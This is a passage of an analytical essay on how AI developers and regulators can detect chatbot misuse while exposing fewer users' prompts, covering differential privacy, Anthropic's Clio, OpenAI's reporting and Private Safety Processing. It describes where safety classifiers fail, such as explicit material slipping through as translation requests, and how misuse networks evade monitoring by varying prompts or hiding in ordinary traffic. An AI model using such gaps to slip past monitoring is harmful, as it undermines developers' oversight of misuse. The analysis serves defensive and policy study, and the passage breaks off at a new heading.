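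Tucker-Ray and colleagues have already applied an outside list to chatbot data. They took the 200 artists people search for most on Google and counted how often prompts to Gemini's image tools named each one. Rembrandt came first. The names came from public search trends, so the list itself revealed nothing about any Gemini user.

A developer could do the same with symptoms, school subjects or programming languages. Sorting conversations would be harder than sorting searches, because a long conversation can cover several subjects, and a user who mentions chest pain may be writing a novel rather than describing their own symptoms. The developer would also have to choose the length of the period to protect. Google's 1.68 covers one day, so the total for someone with a chronic illness who searched for the same three symptoms every day would reach 7 × 1.68, or about 11.8, within a week.

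## Can statistics that hide individuals reveal misuse?

A developer could publish counts of chatbot topics protected by differential privacy, much as Google did with its symptom searches. Those counts would help researchers learn what people ask about, but they would be far less useful for finding misusers, because differential privacy hides misusers as well as everyone else.

Suppose a regulator sees only a developer's published statistics and suspects that one particular user is planning an attack with the chatbot's help. The regulator needs a test, meaning some rule for deciding from the statistics whether to flag this user. The test's true positive rate is how often it would flag the user if the statistics included the user's data. Its false positive rate is how often it would flag the user if they didn't. If the statistics are (ε, δ)-differentially private for each user, every possible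 test obeys

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

*On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) defines differential privacy through limits of this kind, and *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves that these limits are equivalent to the usual definition. To derive the limit from the usual definition, let S be the set of outputs that would make the regulator flag the user. The true positive rate is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] and the false positive rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], and the definition caps the true positive rate at e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ.

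If a test wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent users and δ is negligible, an ε of 1 limits it to catching at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, of true cases. An ε of 5 raises that limit to about 15%.

This test detects whether the user's data are present, while the regulator wants to know what the data contain. For a count of accounts that asked about planning an attack, the two questions are equivalent, since only those accounts change the count. For statistics to which everyone contributes, replacing a misuser's records with innocent ones means removing one person and adding another. That can double ε, which would raise the 0.27% to about 0.74%.

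Accepting more false alarms doesn't make the test useful. Kairouz and colleagues also give a limit on missed cases. Under that limit, a test that catches 90% of misusers at ε = 1 must also flag at least 73% of innocent users.

Misusers are also rare. If a service has a million users and 100 of them are planning serious harm, the test at ε = 5 would find at most 15 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 1,000 other people. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives a formula for how sure anyone can become from a given starting probability. Starting from one in 10,000, the regulator could become at most 1.5% sure that a particular user is planning serious harm at ε = 5, and 0.03% sure at ε = 1. A tip-off would raise the starting probability, but then most of the regulator's certainty would come from the tip-off rather than the statistics.

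To catch 90% of misusers with 0.1% false positives, the developer would need an ε of at least ln 900, or about 6.8. Everyone else would get the same weak guarantee, under which an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a given person's data are included could become 99.9% sure.

This limit doesn't apply to a developer that holds the usage log, which could publish statistics with an ε of 1 and still use the log to ban a suspect. It affects outsiders and any developer that has blocked its own access to the log. In Google's system for its Recorder app, only noisy totals leave the sealed part of the processor, so the limit applies to Google too.

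### Networks of accounts

Differential privacy protects a group of people much less than it protects one person. If the guarantee for each account has an ε of 1, the guarantee for 500 accounts together has an ε of 500, which is practically no protection. If each account adds at most 1 to a count, a network of 500 accounts can add up to 500, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

In practice, the main obstacle to spotting such a network is ordinary variation in use. The table shows how often an analyst would notice a network in the week it appears, if they accept one false alarm per 1,000 weeks. The noise has an ε of 1. The last two columns add normal week-to-week variation with a standard deviation of 20 or 300 accounts.

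| Accounts in the network | Noise only | Noise plus variation of 20 | Noise plus variation of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 15% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 97% | 0.3% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 8% |

If the added noise is the only source of variation in a count, one account is detected as often as the formal limit allows, and five accounts are as exposed as a single account would be at ε = 5. Beyond about ten accounts, the noise hardly hides them. But the number of users in a broad category such as "marketing", which has tens of thousands, might easily vary by 300 from one week to the next and hide a network of 500. The same network would be obvious in a category with about 400 regular users, where the count might vary by only 20.

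Narrow categories are therefore much better for finding networks, but someone has to think of them in advance or discover them privately. Private discovery loses rare topics, as it did in Urania, though a topic shared by 500 accounts would usually be kept. An analyst watching 1,000 narrow categories would also get about one false alarm a week at the rate in the table.

A privacy guarantee that covers whole users requires a cap on how much each user adds to a count. This cap can also hide misuse, because an account that sends 50,000 spam messages may look the same in the count as an account that sends one.

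The people behind a network can also make its traffic look ordinary. In September 2026 Jayaprakash reported for Reuters that Anthropic had accused two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of passing their own customers' live conversations through Claude and training on its replies. If so, the prompts were real people's questions, and a count of topics might show more traffic but nothing odd about it.

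### What Anthropic found with Clio

Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented attempt to find misuse by summarising conversations, and it doesn't try to hide individuals when used for safety work. For that work, Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum group sizes and privacy audit, and authorised staff can link the results to accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues describe three kinds of coordinated abuse that these runs revealed. In late September 2024, Anthropic found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were an automated spam network and removed them. In another large group of conversations, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. The third investigation began with heavy traffic from several accounts and found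 that their owners were reselling access to Claude.

A differentially private count might also have shown the keyword and role-play networks if they were large enough, but Tamkin and colleagues don't give the networks' sizes. The count would probably have missed the resellers, because it limits how much each account can contribute, which makes several very busy accounts look like several ordinary ones.

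Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it caught some networks that had varied the format of their prompts enough to get past software that searches for matching text. Designated staff then reviewed conversations before Anthropic removed any accounts, and no noisy statistic could have replaced that review.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for unanticipated problems after its October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and again before that year's US elections. For the elections, Claude picked out conversations about US politics and voting, which Clio then grouped. Most groups were harmless, such as questions about how the political system works. Staff looked further into a few and removed some accounts.

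Clio was also useful for checking Anthropic's safety classifiers, the software that flags harmful conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. Tamkin and colleagues then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

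The disagreements showed where the classifiers failed. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. They flagged 31% of conversations in a group that asked for unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs, programmers who asked about security, and Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about combat statistics.

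Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as correct for this comparison. The 0.71 therefore measures how well two automated methods agree, and it would not reflect any kind of misuse that both missed.

This sort of check would still work well under differential privacy. Suppose a group contains 1,000 accounts and the classifiers flag 310 of them. With an ε of 1 for each count, the noise would typically change the 31% rate by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. A developer or regulator could see that a safeguard was failing without learning whose conversations it had missed.

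Aggregated statistics are much worse at revealing rare behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", and give a single case of extreme misuse as an example. Switching off the privacy protections doesn't fix this, because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations. Its clustering method assigns every conversation to some group, so one dangerous request could end up in a large group of harmless ones whose description never mentions it. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

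A lone user planning serious harm can thus disappear even from summaries made without noise or thresholds. Finding such a user requires examining individual accounts. Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had identified the accounts, and Anthropic summarised each one separately.

### Protecting everyone except the targets

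Acting against someone who misuses a system can expose somebody else. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives an example. You have a rare, stigmatised disease and have discussed it with your uncle, who is a specialist, and with your small-town doctor. Police arrest both men for Medicare fraud connected with the disease. Your neighbours wonder what links the two men and realise that you are the link.

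*Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes a search that limits this kind of exposure. The paper divides a population into protected people and targets, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease. An agency has records of who is in contact with whom, and can find out whether someone is a target by investigating them. It can't investigate everybody, so it uses the contacts to decide whom to investigate.

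Ordinary differential privacy would hide the targets as well, so Kearns and colleagues change which datasets it compares. Two networks G and G′ now count as neighbours only if they contain the same targets and differ in the contacts of a single protected person. A search A satisfies protected differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(G′) ∈ S].

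The output is a list of confirmed targets. It may reveal anything about them, including their contacts with each other, but the probability of each possible list must stay almost the same if any one protected person's contacts change.

The search starts with a known target and checks that person's contacts, then the contacts of any targets among them, until it finds no more targets. This part needs no noise because it lists every target in the connected group, regardless of which protected people are in contact with them.

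To reach a separate group of targets, the search scores everyone it hasn't yet investigated by how close they are to the known targets, for example by the number of contacts they share. It adds Laplace noise to each score, then investigates people in order from the highest noisy score until it finds a new target. The noise limits what an observer can infer about someone like the patient, who connects two targets without being one. The total privacy loss from finding k separate groups is (k − 1)ε, however many targets each group contains.

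Kearns and colleagues tested the search on a network of 235,710 film actors and another of 956,043 scientists, with artificially chosen targets and an ε of 0.05 for each jump to a new group. When most targets belonged to one big group, the private search found nearly as many as a search without noise. It fell further behind when the targets formed several medium-sized groups. When the targets were scattered in small groups, both searches mostly investigated protected people and found few targets.

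A chatbot developer could adapt this method by linking accounts that share a payment card or send near-identical prompts. Reviewing an account's conversations would serve as the investigation. Judging by these experiments, the method would work best against large networks, and a lone misuser with no link to a known one would again be the hardest to find.

The guarantee covers only what an observer can learn from the list. It depends on investigations being secret, and Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that even a secret investigation intrudes on the person investigated. With more noise, their search needs more investigations to achieve the same results. They also point out that an agency could satisfy the guarantee perfectly, with ε = 0, by investigating everyone, since the list would not depend on anybody's contacts.

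They dismiss that option as too expensive and hard to defend when an investigation means surveillance or a background check. A chatbot developer, though, can do it cheaply because software can check every conversation. If the software never made a mistake, the list of banned accounts would reveal nothing about anyone else, even though the software had read everyone's prompts.

### When the data themselves decide who is a target

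Kearns and colleagues assume that being a target is separate from the private data. Infection, for example, is a fact about someone's body, while the search protects their contacts. Misuse of a chatbot, however, consists of what a person typed, which is also the data that needs protection. Kearns and colleagues leave this harder case open.

*How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) addresses one version of this problem, in which a record stands out because few others resemble it. The paper first shows why ordinary differential privacy can't identify such records accurately. If two datasets differ by one record, and the correct answer to "does this dataset contain that anomaly?" is yes for one and no for the other, any ε-differentially private method must answer wrongly for at least one of them with a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^ε).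 At ε = 0.1 that is 47.5%, close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

Their alternative, called sensitive privacy, gives full protection only to records that are normal or nearly normal. A record is an anomaly if at most β records, including itself, are within a distance r of it. An anomaly is nearly normal, and so keeps full protection, if adding or removing up to k records could make it normal.

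Suppose β is 100 and k is 10. A record in a neighbourhood of 95 is an anomaly, but six more records nearby would make it normal, so it stays protected. A record in a neighbourhood of 20 is too isolated to get the same protection, and the method can identify it with an error of at most about 0.08%, with ε still at 0.1. Anomalies usually lose protection gradually as they become more unusual.

Asif and colleagues report that the method found 99.7% of anomalies in a set of 284,807 card transactions at ε = 0.1, compared with 52.5% for the best method under ordinary differential privacy. Nearly all the transactions it flagged were real anomalies. It did much worse on a small set of 3,772 thyroid records, where about 69% of those it flagged were normal.

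An anomaly in these tests is an unusual record, not necessarily a harmful one. The card results show that the method can find odd transactions, but not how many of them were fraudulent. In a chatbot log, someone with a rare illness or an obscure hobby could be as isolated as someone planning an attack, and would lose protection in the same way. If 500 spam accounts sent near-identical prompts, each would have 499 close neighbours, so with β at 100, all of them would count as normal and keep their full protection.

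*DPOAD* (2022) makes a similar trade-off for companies that send their data to an outside analyst. The company first releases versions of the data that are too noisy for finding anomalies. The analyst uses them to estimate how the data are distributed, and the company uses that estimate to reduce the protection of records that look abnormal. This keeps normal records private from the analyst, but abnormal behaviour may still be innocent.

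### Who decides who is a target

Someone has to decide who loses protection. Kearns and colleagues give that decision to the agency that holds the data, and they assume that its investigations are infallible. Asif and colleagues mostly leave the thresholds to experts in the field. Anthropic writes the usage policy, runs the search, reviews the accounts and imposes the bans itself.

That is a lot of power, and the formal guarantee doesn't limit it. A government could declare journalists' sources to be targets, run the same search with the same ε, and truthfully claim that everyone outside the target group had a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like Clio could be used to violate privacy or civil liberties. Their safeguards limit access, data collection and retention, and Clio doesn't support analysis by location. Anthropic itself controls all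 of these safeguards.

The people who lose protection are not necessarily criminals. Asif and colleagues defend weaker privacy for some records partly by citing EU data protection law, which they read as allowing it for illegal activity. But a company's rules can forbid much more than the law does. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed in 2024 was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which is ordinarily legal but against Anthropic's policy.

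Honest mistakes could affect more people than abuse of the power does. If a review wrongly labels 1% of innocent users as targets, a service with a million users would strip about 10,000 innocent people of their protection to find 100 misusers. Such mistakes can happen easily, as when job seekers' CVs set off Anthropic's classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues said in 2024 that, partly for this reason, Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on a Clio group alone.

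One defence of these methods is that a developer with a usage log can already single people out, and a written definition of who is excluded at least gives outsiders something to challenge. Kearns and colleagues are surely right that few people would defend the privacy rights of actual terrorists. But an agency can identify actual terrorists only by investigating people, many of whom turn out to be innocent. Protected differential privacy limits what the final list reveals about those people's contacts, but not what the investigators learn.

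## How can developers detect misuse while exposing fewer prompts?

Somebody usually has to read a conversation to tell whether it describes a planned attack or the plot of a thriller. Software selects the conversations for review, and it makes mistakes, so reviewers also see the prompts of users who have done nothing wrong. How much they see of these users' activity depends on how often the software wrongly flags a conversation and how much of each account reviewers can open.

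### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the four-stage process that the company used to look for violent misuse of ChatGPT as of April 2026.

1. Software screens what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, reasoning models that can weigh up an exchange, blocklists, and hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known harmful material.
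2. Trained staff examine whatever the software flags. They can see the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and relevant behaviour over time. OpenAI limits their access, makes them work in secure systems and binds them to confidentiality.
3. The reviewers dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or find a violation. For serious violations, OpenAI disables the account and may ban the person's other accounts. The user can appeal.
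4. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, sometimes with help from mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. The user need not have mentioned a target, a weapon or a time.

Governments can also request data themselves. Under a policy in force since January, OpenAI hands over user data only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

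OpenAI handles child sexual abuse material separately because the law requires the company to report it. In the same six months, it sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases, though one user can account for several reports. OpenAI says a report may include the illegal material itself and details about the user.

Reports to the police about violence are far rarer. OpenAI made more than 200 between July and September 2026, according to a company post examined in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). If each referral and each government request concerned one user, OpenAI volunteered information about more users in those three months than the number whose conversations governments had requested in the previous six.

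OpenAI reported the 200 without naming the countries involved or saying how many users it had screened, how many arrests there were, or what the figure was in any earlier quarter. Even if the number has risen, outsiders can't tell whether more people are making threats, the software has improved, or OpenAI has lowered its threshold.

The company cited two news stories to support its claim that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. One is about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested around 20 June and his referral probably isn't one of the 200.

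The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his prompts but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators could not see what he was responding to, or whether ChatGPT had treated the exchange as fiction. Handing over less text usually protects the user, but here it may have left out evidence that would have helped him.

### The case for reporting more

Canadian police say an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (21 February 2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account in June 2025 without telling the police.

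OpenAI's software had flagged the suspect's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the authorities. The Standard adds that some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to call the police, but the leaders decided against it.

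OpenAI said the activity had not met its test of an imminent threat, and that alerting the police more widely could cause unintended harm. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "grossly insufficient". According to Fortune (2026), Eby wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report.

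The software and the first human review both worked in this case. OpenAI failed to act on text its staff had already read, so the case supports a lower threshold for telling the police but not broader reading of users' prompts.

How much lower the threshold should be depends on how many similar accounts OpenAI's staff considered and did not report, which OpenAI hasn't published. Suppose there were 500 in a year, and one of the owners went on to attack somebody. Reporting them all might have prevented that attack, but it would also have sent police to 499 people who were never going to hurt anyone. If there were only 10, the argument for reporting all of them would be much stronger.

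### Why most flags are wrong

Dangerous users are so rare that even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to dangerous users. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 95 dangerous accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones.

There are 100 dangerous accounts, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 10,000. Only about 1 flag in 106 is right. In general, if p is the share of accounts that are dangerous, t the share of those the classifier catches and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

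pt / [pt + (1 − p)f].

Catching the last 5% of dangerous accounts would barely change the share of flags that are correct, while lowering the false alarm rate would change it much more. For half the flags to be correct, that rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 105,000.

A second check can achieve some of this. In the table below, the check keeps 90% of the dangerous accounts that reach it.

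| | Dangerous accounts | Innocent accounts | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | About 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| Left after a check that clears 90% of innocent accounts | About 86 | About 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
| Left after a check that clears 99% of innocent accounts | About 86 | About 100 | Nearly half |

If the second check is also software, people might need to read only about 190 accounts rather than 10,000. But clearing 99% is optimistic, because the first check has already flagged every account that reaches the second as dangerous. If one model wrongly flags a crime writer's prompts, another may well do so for the same reason.

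The number of innocent people flagged also depends on whether the false alarm rate applies to accounts or to conversations. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations, and its mistakes are independent, someone with 50 conversations has about a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag. Across 10 million such accounts, nearly 490,000 innocent people would be flagged, rather than the 10,000 expected if the 0.1% applied to accounts. Heavy users would be the most exposed, as they are in topic counts, because each conversation is another chance for a false flag.

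### Weak signs across many conversations

Developers increasingly want to screen a person's conversations together, because a series can reveal misuse even when each conversation looks harmless. Suppose a warning sign is twice as common in dangerous users' conversations as in other users' conversations. One conversation with the sign raises the chance that the user is dangerous from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, which is still too low to be useful.

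If the signs are independent, each new one doubles the odds again. Ten of them raise the chance to about 1 in 100, and 20 raise it to about 91%. In practice, the signs are rarely independent. Someone writing a novel about a bombing may show the same sign in 20 conversations, all for the same innocent reason, so it would be wrong to count each one as new evidence.

To combine signs of misuse from several conversations, the developer must be able to tell which conversations belong together, and some record of the earlier ones must exist. Both requirements conflict with zero data retention, under which a developer promises not to keep a business customer's prompts or the model's replies after processing a request.

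Anthropic requires businesses that use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their text for 30 days, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports. The rule covers every model in the Mythos class and future models with similar abilities, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (2026). Anthropic largely keeps to zero retention for its other models. The new rule angered some companies that handle confidential data.

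Keeping logs for only 30 days also limits what Anthropic can detect from the text alone. The Brazilian farmer's alleged conversations with ChatGPT ran for two months, so a 30-day log would never have held all of them at once.

### Who sees what

Developers have several alternatives to a log that staff can search. The table compares them by what the staff can read.

| Design | Text the developer keeps | What its staff can read | Main weakness |
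|---|---|---|---|
| Screening each request, then deleting it | None | Only an alert | Misses patterns across requests |
| Screening related requests in storage the customer controls | None that staff can unlock | The type of alert and its severity | Staff can't check whether the alert is right |
| Screening inside a TEE | None outside the sealed area | Whatever the approved software releases | Depends on the hardware and on what the software looks for |
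| Staged review with logged access | A usage log | More of an account as suspicion grows | Innocent people's text still reaches reviewers |
| Matching against known harmful material | Matching files, for reporting | The matching files | Can't find anything new |

The first design checks each request automatically as it arrives, and OpenAI already does this for its zero-retention customers. These checks can block a dangerous reply immediately, but they don't take earlier requests into account.

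### Private Safety Processing

In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect patterns of misuse without giving up zero data retention (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Conversations stay on the customer's computers or, in an option then still under development, on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated systems examine related interactions for signs of misuse. If they find any, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the full alert.

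OpenAI promises that its staff can't read the conversations, even after an alert, and that they hold no copy of the keys. The company can still use the alert to decide whether to act against the customer. Customers can choose to share the relevant text to appeal or to help with an investigation. OpenAI was testing the system with a few customers in August, and Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* gives 22 September as the start of a wider release.

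An alert of this kind carries far less information than a prompt can. If there are 20 categories and four levels of severity, there are 80 possible alerts, so each one gives OpenAI no more information than the answers to about six or seven yes-or-no questions. But repeated alerts reveal more, and even a single alert can be sensitive, since "planning violence, severe" is a serious thing for a company to have on file about anyone.

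The system can also produce as many false alarms as before. In the earlier example, 105 of every 106 alerts concern an innocent account, and OpenAI's staff can no longer read the text to find out which ones. A company that banned every account with an alert would cut off about 10,000 innocent users to stop 95 dangerous ones. Innocent people lose less privacy under this design, but they may be more likely to be punished by mistake.

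The customer therefore has to investigate. That can work well when the customer is a hospital and the suspect is one of its employees, because the hospital can check its own records and knows what the employee's job involves. It works badly when the customer is the suspect, because the customer then holds the evidence and decides whether OpenAI may see it.

The employees could argue over the Tumbler Ridge account because they could read its messages. If they had seen only a category and a severity, they would have had little to argue about, and OpenAI could have told the police little more than that there had been an alert.

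Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about who should hold the evidence. He says Anthropic wants enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants the customer to keep the evidence and the developer to receive the alert. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes him saying that OpenAI's design is feasible and that verifying it is the hard part.

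The software can't judge encrypted conversations without either decrypting them somewhere or using special methods that compute on encrypted data. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement which approach the software uses, where any decryption happens, or how a customer could confirm that nothing else leaves the system. The company promised a technical paper for September.

Another question is what the software stores. Gogia points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without keeping some record of earlier behaviour. That record might be the text itself or scores computed from it. If OpenAI kept only the scores, it could truthfully say it kept no prompts while still keeping information derived from them.

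OpenAI says it built the system partly to detect coordination between accounts. Coordination is harder to detect than a pattern within one customer's data, because each customer holds its own text under its own keys. To detect two customers working together, the system would have to compare something from both, and OpenAI does not explain in the announcement what it would compare.

OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible customers of its API, the interface through which businesses build on its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The option doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans. Even for business customers, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse material, so that staff can review and report them.

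OpenAI says it is developing security features that would keep ordinary users' conversations private even from its own employees. It plans exceptions for automatic monitoring and for human review of the most serious risks, such as threats to someone's life. These exceptions would bring back the problem of false flags, though for fewer people if the software escalates only the most serious cases.

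### Screening in sealed hardware

Running the screening software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) could answer some of the questions about verification, because customers could check which program was reading their prompts. The software would output only an alert.

OpenAI has begun using hardware of this kind to run its models. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman announced a trial of Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. The customers' prompts and the model's replies stay encrypted as they pass through isolated hardware whose security outsiders can check. A program that screens for misuse could run on the same hardware.

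In Google's provably private insights, noise protects each person whatever question Google asks. Noise can't do this for an alert about one account, because the alert is meant to reveal something about that user. A developer might run a program that checks whether a user is planning an attack. If somebody changed it to check whether the user is organising a union, the developer would learn that instead, even with the hardware working as designed.

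The privacy of a sealed screening system therefore depends on the list of things it looks for. Customers need a way to know what is on that list and when it changes. Publishing every detail of a classifier would also help people who want to misuse the model, so a developer might publish the categories and let an independent auditor inspect the rest. The hardware could then prove that the running program is the one the auditor approved.

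None of this makes the alerts more accurate. Someone must still decide what to do about the 105 false ones, and a person can check them only if the sealed system releases some text. A developer could limit that release to the most severe alerts, or require approval from someone outside the team that wants to read the text.

### Showing reviewers less

Developers that keep a usage log can still reduce how much of it people read. In the earlier example, the classifier flags 10,000 innocent accounts. If each has 50 conversations and reviewers open each account's full history, they can see 500,000 conversations from these accounts.

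Suppose reviewers first read only the conversation that raised the flag, and that this is enough to clear nine in ten accounts. They would read 10,000 conversations at the first stage, then the other 49 conversations from each of the remaining 1,000 accounts, which adds 49,000. The total falls to 59,000, a reduction of 88%, and most innocent users would have only one conversation read. Reviewers might wrongly clear someone whose plans show only in the full history, so the first stage needs a fairly cautious threshold.

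Logging helps with a different danger, employees who abuse their access. If the system records who opened an account, when and why, and someone else checks those records, an employee who looks up a former partner is likely to be caught. Logging doesn't reduce the amount of innocent text that honest reviewers read.

Developers can also remove names before review, but this is weak protection, since masking did little to stop the AI agents that Wen and Li tested from identifying people. A human reviewer has less time than an agent and no reason to search the web, so the risk from any one review is smaller. But a reviewer who knows the writer could recognize them without searching. Removing names can also hide details the reviewer needs, such as the name of a school, which may distinguish a credible threat from a violent fantasy.

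Reviewers looking for coordinated misuse can often start with a group of accounts, as Anthropic's staff do with Clio's safety mode. If 500 accounts send nearly the same prompt, reading a few of those prompts may be enough to understand the rest.

### Matching known material

Hash matching exposes the smallest amount of innocent text because it doesn't require judging what a user meant. With exact fingerprints, two different files practically never match by accident, so the base-rate problem almost disappears. If the false alarm rate were one in a billion files, a service that checked 100 million innocent files would have about a one-in-ten chance of a false match. Systems that also recognise altered copies have a higher error rate.

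Fingerprint matching only detects material that someone has already found and added to the list. It works for images that people share repeatedly, but does little to detect a conversation in which someone plans an attack in their own words, or harmful material that a model has just generated, because neither is on the list. Developers have to use classifiers and human review for those, even though these methods produce false flags.

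Whoever controls the list could misuse that power, as could whoever controls the questions in a sealed system. Software that matches abuse images could match a banned political pamphlet just as accurately if someone added it to the list. A developer can limit this risk by taking its list from an outside body with a narrow purpose and letting others audit it.

### When the developer doesn't know who is asking

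Anonymous access services strip the account details from prompts, so the developer sees thousands of people as a single customer. This removes the link between one person's prompts, which much of this detection depends on. The developer can still screen each prompt, and the model can still refuse a dangerous request. But the developer can't tell whether 20 weak signs came from one person or from 20 different people. In the earlier example, someone who showed all 20 signs had a 91% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 50,000 for someone who showed only one.

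The developer also can't ban one person it can't distinguish from the others, so its only sanction is to suspend the service, which would punish every customer for the conduct of one. The service may be able to tell its customers apart and screen them itself, but it would then have to keep the linked record that many of them are paying to avoid.

As a partial solution, the service could give each customer a random code that changes at regular intervals, as Apple does with the identifiers for its map requests. Longer intervals make misuse easier to detect but give customers less privacy. Suppose the 20 signs are spread evenly over four weeks. With weekly codes, the developer sees five signs under each code, which raises the chance of danger only to about 1 in 3,000. A four-week code would bring that chance back to 91%, but it would also create a four-week pseudonymised record of every customer,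 and such records are often enough to identify a person.

Developers could also link anonymous prompts by their content, but they would get far more false matches than true ones. Suppose an anonymous service has a million customers, 10 of whom are dangerous people the developer has already banned. At the rates Pham and colleagues measured for general chatbot users, the developer would find about one of the 10 and wrongly link about 100,000 other people to a banned account.

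## What can regulators learn without seeing prompts?

A developer that investigates misuse usually has to let some of its staff read conversations. A regulator can often manage with less, depending on what it wants to know. Privacy-protected statistics can show roughly how many accounts use a chatbot to write scam messages. To find out whether the developer's software catches them, someone has to test it and inspect a sample of its decisions. Only an account's own records can show what its user wrote before a pensioner lost her savings.

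### Counting misuse

Noise hardly affects a count of this kind. If each account can change the count by at most 1, and the count has an ε of 1, the noise will rarely move it by more than 5. Errors in the developer's classifier matter far more. Let r be the share of accounts the classifier flags, t the share of misusers it catches and f its false alarm rate. The true share of misusers is then

p = (r − f)/(t − f).

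Suppose 200,000 of a service's 10 million accounts are used to write scam messages. A classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts, so it flags 199,800 in total. A regulator who knows the catch rate but thinks the false alarm rate is 0.09% would estimate about 201,000 scam accounts, an error of only about 0.5%.

The same mistake ruins an estimate of something rare. If 100 accounts belong to people planning serious violence, the classifier flags about 10,095 accounts, and the regulator estimates that there are about 1,150 such people's accounts. If the regulator instead assumes a false alarm rate of 0.11%, the estimate falls below zero.

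Reading a random sample of the flagged accounts works much better. A sample of 1,000 of those 10,095 accounts would contain about nine real cases, which implies a total between 45 and 180. An independent inspector could read the sample at the developer's offices and tell the regulator only that nine of the 1,000 accounts were real cases.

### Testing safeguards

That estimate assumes that the classifier catches 95% of misusers. A regulator can check this without seeing any user's data by opening its own accounts and sending the requests a misuser might send. If the classifier flags 190 of 200 test accounts, the true rate for accounts like these is probably between 91% and 97%. The developer must not know which accounts are tests. Real misusers may also be harder to spot than officials imitating them, so the test could overstate how many the classifier catches.

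False alarms are harder to test because they depend on what ordinary people write. But the developer could publish how often its reviewers overturn a flag, broken down by language and subject. Differential privacy would barely distort these counts because they are large.

### Investigating one case

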